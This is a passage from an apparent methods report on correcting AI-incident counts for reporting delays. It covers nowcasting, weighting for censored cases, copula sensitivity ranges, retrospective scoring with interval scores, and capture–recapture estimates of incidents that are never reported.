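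The amount of data limits how many parameters a correction can have. Crevecoeur and colleagues fitted 125 parameters to 274,187 claims, but the AI Incident Database has only about 1,700 incidents, enough for a handful of parameters. Too many parameters can make a model's predictions unreliable. One of the models Verbelen and colleagues compared had a separate parameter for every incident date. On Sunday 11 January 2004, someone reported a claim on the day of the accident, which almost never happened on a Sunday, and this led the model to predict 96,995 unreported claims.

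Even a perfect model can't remove the effect of chance. Crevecoeur and colleagues also simulated an insurer with two claims a day, slightly more than the rate at which AIID has been adding incidents. The typical error in the estimated number of unreported claims was around 20% for every method, including a model with the same structure as the simulation.

Both insurance studies also found that claims dated to the first or fifteenth of a month had longer delays, probably because people who reported late had forgotten the exact date and chose a round one. Incidents that AIID's editors could date only by a lawsuit may differ from the rest in a similar way, so a delay model could include a marker for uncertain dates.

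### Using only recent months

When delays change over time for unknown reasons, the analyst can estimate them using only data from the last few months. This reduces bias from outdated delays but leaves fewer incidents to base the estimate on.

Suppose each month provides about 70 incidents with a delay of at most one month, roughly as in the invented table. About a third of them take a full month, and this share moves by one percentage point every month. The estimate then has two errors, in percentage points:

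| Months used | Typical chance error | Error from outdated months | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Three or four months would be best here. In a category with a tenth as many incidents, chance matters more, and eight or nine months would be best. The analyst doesn't know how fast the drift is, so these figures are a guide to the trade-off and can't replace judgement.

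Only old incidents can show how common long delays are, so a short window can update the shares for the first few delays but must leave the rest unchanged. The problem is worse after an abrupt change. In the simulation of the online reporting tool, Crevecoeur and colleagues judged a year of new data too little for a yearly chain ladder, so they fitted it to old and new claims together.

### Setting batches aside

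Crevecoeur and colleagues removed 559 claims from their data because a change in the insurer's reporting system had produced them. An analyst of AI incidents can take look-back entries out of the delay estimate in the same way and add them back to the count afterwards:

$$\hat N_u = \frac{C_u^{\text{routine}}}{F^{\text{routine}}(d)} + B_u$$

Here $B_u$ is the number of incidents from month $u$ that entered in batches. In the example of the volunteer who found 30 forgotten January incidents in court records, this adjustment brings April's estimate back down from 176 to 128. January's total is 80 + 30 = 110.

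Analysts should estimate the trend from the routine entries alone, which rise from 80 in January to 128 in April. An analyst who expects equally thorough searches of the later months can also publish the 176 as a separate figure, stating that assumption.

The analyst has to know which entries came from a batch. AIID's editors sometimes announce that they are working through older cases, and a run of consecutive incident numbers with old dates is another clue. Removing a batch makes recent corrections too small if the search that produced it also found incidents that would soon have arrived by the normal route, because leaving those out makes routine reporting look faster than it is.

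### Weighting the cases that remain

Censoring needs different remedies because the cases still waiting to be recorded are visible. In the earlier example of the regulator's list of ten collisions, two were entered in the database at month 1, company lawyers withdrew three at month 2, and one more was entered at month 3. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share recorded by month 3 was 36%.

Suppose the list shows who was hurt. Of the eight collisions still waiting after the first month, two caused injuries and six didn't, and all three that the lawyers withdrew were injury-free. An injury-free collision therefore had a one in two chance of staying on the list, so each one that stayed should count twice. In general, the weight of case $i$ at time $t$ is

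$$w_i(t) = \frac{1}{P(\text{still followed at } t \mid x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ stands for the recorded variables. The analyst then runs Kaplan–Meier with the sum of the weights in place of the number of cases.

The two injury collisions and three injury-free ones have a combined weight of 2 + 6 = 8. If the collision recorded at month 3 caused injuries, its weight is 1, so the estimated share still unrecorded is 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.70 and the estimated share recorded is 30%. If it was injury-free, its weight is 2, so the estimated share still unrecorded is 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.60 and the estimated share recorded is 40%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share recorded is 36% in both cases.

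The weighting works only if the recorded variables account for the differences between collisions that leave the list and those that stay. If the lawyers withdrew collisions with embarrassing video footage and the list doesn't mention footage, the weights won't correct for it. The weights also can't help if the lawyers withdraw every injury-free collision, because none is left to represent those withdrawn. If only one in twenty remained, it would count as twenty collisions, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on what happened to it.

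### Copulas when the reason is unrecorded

When nobody recorded the reason, the analyst can assume how strongly delay and withdrawal are related and calculate the correction under that assumption. A copula can express this relationship by linking a case's delay to the time when observation of the case ends. Ming Zheng and John Klein showed in 1995 that anyone who knows this copula can recover the distribution of the delay, even when only the earlier of the two times is observed for each case. The copula that Michaelides and colleagues fitted to two insurance coverages doesn't serve this purpose, because it links the delays of the two coverages and assumes that both are independent of censoring.

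The calculation is short for the Clayton copula, a common choice with one parameter, $\theta$. Let $R_j$ be the share of all cases that are still waiting and under observation just before time $t_j$, and $R_j^+$ the share just after it. The probability $S(t)$ of waiting longer than $t$ then satisfies

$$S(t)^{-\theta} = 1 + \sum_{t_j \le t}\left[(R_j^+)^{-\theta} - R_j^{-\theta}\right]$$

The sum includes only times when the database recorded a case. For the ten collisions, the share falls from 1 to 0.8 at month 1 and from 0.5 to 0.4 at month 3. With a $\theta$ of 2, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5625 + 2.25 = 3.8125, so $S$ is about 0.51 and the share recorded is about 49%.

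Kendall's tau for this copula is $\theta/(\theta+2)$, which makes the assumed strength of the dependence easier to interpret. A positive tau means that collisions that left early would also have entered the database early, while a negative tau means they would have entered late.

| Assumed tau | Share recorded by month 3 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 30% |
| −0.5 | 32% |
| 0 (Kaplan–Meier) | 36% |
| 0.25 | 41% |
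| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 60% |

The two extremes match the earlier limits of 30% and 60%. The copula adds a scale between them, and the analyst has to choose a point on it because, as Tsiatis proved, the observed data can't determine which point is correct. An analyst can estimate $\theta$ by also assuming exact shapes for both distributions, but the estimate then depends on those shapes, which can't be fully checked against the observed data. It is more honest to report that the share is between 32% and 49% if tau is between −0.5 and 0.5. Tracing even one of the withdrawn collisions would narrow this range more than a better model would.

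Zaroudi and colleagues used a copula for a different purpose in claims reserving, to link a claim's delay to the time since the previous accident. Both times are observed for reported claims, so the data contain some information about the strength of this link, provided that the method allows for truncation. But they chose a Clayton copula with a positive $\theta$, in which long gaps between accidents go with long delays. If a burst of AI incidents overwhelms a few editors, short gaps go with long delays, which this version of the model can't represent.

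### A range for April

The newest month of an AI incident count needs a similar assumption. The reporting table can't show whether April's first-month fraction is still 0.5, so the analyst should repeat the correction with other plausible values. A reasonable range would be based on how much the fraction has varied in months that are now complete, and would be wider if a rule or the editorial team has changed. Ideally, the analyst chooses the range before calculating the results.

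April has 64 records and March has 84. If the change affects only April incidents, for example because of a new rule, March's corrected count stays at 112. If the editors' speed changed for all incidents during April, the fraction of March incidents entered so far changes too. Editors entered half of the March incidents in March and a share $F$ of the rest in April, so the fraction is 0.5 + 0.5$F$.

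| April's first-month fraction | April, corrected | Change from March if only April's incidents are affected | March, corrected, if the editors' speed changed | Change from March in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 183 | +63% | 124 | +47% |
| 0.5 | 128 | +14% | 112 | +14% |
| 0.65 | 98 | −12% | 102 | −3% |
| 0.8 | 80 | −29% | 93 | −14% |

The rise from March to April does not hold after the adjustment, because it becomes a fall once the fraction exceeds 0.57, or 0.62 if the editors' speed changed. The uncertainty range for the original estimate of $F(0)$ already reached 0.58, so the rise was doubtful even if delays were independent.

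The comparison with January is more reliable. The raw count fell by 20%, from 80 to 64, but every estimate for April in the table is at least 80. The lowest estimate is somewhat uncertain because of chance. With a fraction of 0.8, April's final count could be anywhere from about 71 to 89. An analyst can therefore say that the apparent 20% fall since January very probably results from late reporting, and that April was at most slightly below January and possibly more than twice as high. February and March each already have 84 records, more than January's 80, so comparing them with January requires no assumption about April's fraction. The rate of growth since January is still uncertain, because the estimates in the table range from no growth to 129%.

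## Checking a corrected count and estimating what is never reported

April's final count is uncertain until the late reports arrive, but an analyst can judge a correction sooner by using older months, whose late reports are already in. A retrospective test applies the correction to an old snapshot of the database and compares the result with the count recorded later.

### Running the test

1. Take a snapshot from the end of a past month, such as April 2025.
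2. Estimate the reported fractions from that snapshot and earlier ones, and correct the recent months.
3. Wait until the longest delay has passed and look up the final counts. With a limit of 12 months, April 2025 is complete at the end of April 2026.
4. Repeat for as many past months as the snapshots allow.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Deleting everything entered after April 2025 from today's database doesn't recreate the old snapshot, because editors have since merged duplicates, corrected dates and removed records. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) warns that tests on finalised data can be misleading about how a method performs in real time.

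Every month should also have the same amount of time for late reports to arrive. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested eight methods against the data as they stood on 8 August 2022. By then, late reports had had 259 days to arrive for the first day of the study, but only 100 for the last. They later thought it would have been better to count reports up to a fixed delay. For AI incidents, the target could be the number recorded within 12 months.

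The correction needs testing at more than one date, since delays may happen to have been stable around any single date. Verbelen and colleagues moved their test date through a whole year of insurance claims. It also helps to report results separately by how old each month was at the test date, because the newest month needs the largest correction and an average over all months can hide a poor result there. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) reported its results this way by day.

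### Scoring the estimates

Suppose the invented database ends up with 120 incidents for April. The estimate at the end of April was 128, with a 95% range of 99 to 157 after allowing for chance and errors in $F$.

Bias is the average of the signed errors, here +8. A method that is 8 too high one month and 8 too low the next has no bias, even though it is wrong by 8 each month.

Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the final count, which should be about 95% for 95% ranges. Twelve monthly tests are too few to measure it well. Even if the ranges are correct, there is about a 12% chance that two or more of the 12 will miss the final count. If the ranges cover only 80%, there is still about a 27% chance that at most one will miss. These percentages are calculated for independent tests, but neighbouring months share the same estimate of $F$, so the 12 tests provide even less information.

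An analyst could get perfect coverage by always giving a range of 0 to 1,000. A proper score removes that temptation, because forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the final count $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\text{IS} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

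The score for a 95% range is its width plus 40 points for every incident by which it misses the final count, so lower is better. If the final count is 120, the range of 99 to 157 scores 58, and the narrower range of 106 to 150, which allows only for chance, scores 44. If the final count is 160, the wider range scores 178 and the narrower one 444.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine several ranges and the central estimate $\hat N$ into a weighted interval score. With $K$ ranges, it is

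$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{2K+1}\left(|y-\hat N| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\text{IS}_k\right)$$

For a single number with no range, this score equals the absolute error, so it works for both a nowcast and a raw count.

A correction should have to beat two baselines, the raw count and leaving out the recent months. The second gives no figure for April, but a reader who sees only complete months will probably assume that the number of incidents has stayed the same. The analyst can therefore score the latest complete month as if it were an estimate for April.

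| Method | Estimate for April | WIS if the final count is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, with its 95% range | 128 | 3.6 |
| Latest complete month (January) | 80 | 40 |
| Raw count | 64 | 56 |

The second baseline is harder to beat when incidents are rare and the trend is flat. In a category with less than one incident a month, the average of the past few years may well do better than any correction.

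### What a faulty correction looks like

Some errors in a correction show up before the final counts are in. When a new snapshot arrives, a good estimate for a given month is about as likely to go down as up. If new snapshots keep raising the estimates for one month after another, the reported fractions are too high, perhaps because reports have become slower. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* that delays were lengthening in the data-breach notices that companies file with eight American states. A correction based on the older notices would have been too low. Estimates that keep falling suggest faster reporting, or a batch of look-back entries in the delay data.

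A sharp rise in the newest month alone is another warning sign, because an error in $F$ has its largest effect there. A real rise stays in the same month in later snapshots. If the rise instead shrinks in the next snapshot and a similar one appears in the new latest month, the correction is producing it.

The analyst should also repeat the calculation with different limits on the delay, such as 6, 12 and 24 months. The totals will rise with the limit, but the growth rate shouldn't change much.

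A limit that is too short is most harmful in months that look nearly complete. In the earlier case, a fifth of incidents are reported after the three-month limit, so April's count eventually reaches 160.

| Snapshot | Recorded for April | Estimate | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | 64 | 128 | 106 to 150 |
| End of June | 112 | 128 | 119 to 137 |

Both estimates are 32 too low, but the June range misses the final count by far more because it is much narrower. Wolffram and colleagues saw this pattern in the German data. Most teams ignored delays of more than about 40 days, although more than 3% of the total was still missing after 70 days. The resulting error was small compared with the wide ranges for the current day, but the ranges for two weeks earlier were narrow and often missed the final value.

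### What tests have found

The German study is unusually convincing because the evaluation plan was published in advance and the teams submitted estimates daily from November 2021 to April 2022. The first count for any day included only 50–60% of the hospitalisations eventually recorded. At the national level, most methods reduced the raw count's error by about 80%, and the best by about 90%. Nearly all the uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The two methods with the best coverage based their ranges on their own past errors.

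The methods failed when reporting changed suddenly. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most estimates for the state were too low.

Johnson and colleagues later found a programming error in one of the two methods with the best coverage. Fixing it improved the national score by about 12%. They also tried correcting each age group with the combined delays of all age groups. This more than doubled the error score for children under five, whose cases were reported faster than average. An analyst who corrects a small category of AI incidents with delays from the whole database takes the same risk.

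Data breaches are closer to AI incidents, because companies may take months to notice or disclose them. Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, used American reports up to December 2022 to predict how many of that year's breaches would be reported within 12 months, and checked the result against reports from 2023. They give the results in dollars, at $4.35 million per breach. Converted back to counts, the last four months look like this:

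| Month of breach (2022) | Recorded by the end of December | Estimate | Eventually recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October | 74 | 139 | 129 |
| November | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December | 155 | 265 | 272 |

The recorded count fell by almost half from September to November, while the eventual count fell by only a tenth. For the whole year, the recorded total was 22% too low and the estimate was 2% too high. The estimate was less accurate for individual months, whose errors partly cancelled out in the yearly total. September's estimate, for example, was 14% too high.

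The paper also reports a typical error of 3.0 for its model and 26.1 for the chain ladder, but this comparison is hard to trust. It lists 7.2 for a second version of the chain ladder and 16.6 for a Poisson model, yet the standard forms of these two methods and the first chain ladder all give the same central estimates. The paper must have used different setups for them, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well the simple chain ladder works. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper mentions 859 breaches over six years but its dollar figures imply about 1,680 in 2022 alone.

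*Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* shows why one test date is not enough. The paper first used the data from December 2017 to predict the counts a year later, and its estimates for the more recent months were too low. When the test was repeated from December 2018, most of the estimates were too high, although those for the newest months were close. An analyst who ran only the first test might have raised all the estimates and made the second set worse. The direction of the trend was more consistent, since both corrected series rose from 2016.

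Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared their series with California's collision reports, but that comparison doesn't show whether they correctly predicted later database entries. They also corrected deepfake counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID) for June to September 2025. Those months are now more than a year past, so anyone could test the correction by applying the same definition of a deepfake incident to a current snapshot and comparing the counts.

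### What a passed test leaves open

A correction that passes every test has predicted the database's eventual counts well, but those counts may not track how many incidents actually happen. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in each of two years, and the share that AIID ever records rises from 10% to 15% because more journalists cover AI. The eventual counts are 100 and 150, so a perfect nowcast would show 50% growth even though the number of incidents stayed the same.

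Avanzi and colleagues call the ratio of reported to actual breaches the reporting propensity. They think changes in this ratio may explain why studies of data breaches disagree about the trend. New reporting laws, more media attention and additional sources can all make a database grow even if the risk stays the same. They used only notices that state laws require, because the rules within each state had stayed fairly consistent.

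The nearest equivalent for AI is national crash reporting in the United States. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The crash must also meet a threshold of harm, such as a deployed airbag or an injured person taken to hospital. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 matching incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90%.

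These counts can include the same crash more than once, because two companies may report it or one company may file a new report when it learns more. If 10% of the 2024 reports and 25% of the 2025 reports were repeats (both invented figures), the number of crashes would have risen by 59% instead of 90%. An analyst should group the reports by vehicle, date and place, and keep the latest version of each.

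The analyst can then compare the benchmark with AIID's corrected count of the same kind of crash. Suppose that count were 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, and the NHTSA totals contained no repeats. AIID would have recorded 5% of the crashes in the first year and 3% in the second, and its growth of 15% would badly understate the real increase. The fall in the share distorts the trend; a low but constant share would not. This comparison cannot be made for scams or chatbot harms, which have no comparable list.

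### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Where no official list exists, two incomplete lists can sometimes give an estimate of the total. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists catch and mark some of the animals in a population, release them and count how many of the marked animals appear in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents and another has 150, and 60 are on both. The second list found 60 of the first list's 200, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, then its 150 entries are 30% of the total, which must be 500. In general, with lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents that share $m$,

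$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500$$

The two lists contain 290 different incidents, so an estimated 210 are on neither. Chance alone puts the total between roughly 420 and 580.

The calculation requires both lists to use the same definition and cover the same period, and the analyst to match incidents correctly. If the analyst overlooks 15 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises to 667. Duplicates also raise the estimate, so the analyst would first need to remove them carefully from the entries in AIM, the OECD's monitor.

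The most doubtful requirement is independence, meaning that being on one list must not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, mostly news. An incident that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both. Suppose 500 incidents make the news, and the lists independently include 40% and 30% of them. The lists then contain 200 and 150 incidents, with 60 on both, as before. The estimate of 500 is correct for incidents in the news, but it leaves out those that were never in the news, and there could be 500 or 5,000 of them.

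Differences in publicity cause the same problem among incidents that do make the news. Suppose there are 1,000 of them:

| | Incidents | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Obscure | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Within each row the lists are independent, but the totals again give an estimate of 500, half the true number. The second list has 30% of the first list's incidents but only 15% of all incidents, so an incident on the first list is twice as likely as the average incident to be on the second. If it is $k$ times as likely, the formula gives $N/k$. An analyst can't determine $k$ from the two lists alone, and so should show the estimated total for several values, such as 500, 750 and 1,000 for a $k$ of 1, 1.5 and 2.

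Estimating each row separately does recover the true totals: 80 × 60/48 = 100 and 120 × 90/12 = 900. However, the second estimate depends on only 12 shared incidents. It also requires a measure of prominence that doesn't depend on whether the databases found the incident.

A third list can reveal some of the dependence between the first two, but not if it draws on the same news. The AIAAIC Repository, an obvious candidate, may have this problem, because Paeth and colleagues describe it and AIM as indexing public reports similar to AIID's. Court filings, consumer complaints or a survey of victims would be better, although court filings are not fully independent of the news because journalists read them too.

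Capture–recapture works on individual records, so an analyst can't apply it to a nowcast, which is only a number. It is also unreliable for recent months, when both databases contain mainly the prominent incidents. In practice, an analyst can estimate the share of incidents that eventually get recorded, using an older period for which late reports have already arrived, and divide the recent nowcast by that share. This assumes that the share has stayed the same.

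### What to publish with a corrected count

Anyone who publishes a corrected count should disclose:

- the date of the snapshot, and whether the delays run to the entry date or to some other date, such as publication
- what counts as one incident, and how the analyst handled duplicates, uncertain dates and look-back entries
- the longest delay allowed, stated as part of the result ("incidents recorded within 12 months")
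- the raw count, reported fraction, corrected count and range for each month
- any known change in reporting rules or editing, and the results under other plausible reported fractions
- the bias, coverage and score in retrospective tests, next to those of both baselines, or a statement that nobody has tested the method
- the reporting table and the code
- whether the figure includes an estimate of never-reported incidents and, if so, the lists and the assumed dependence behind it
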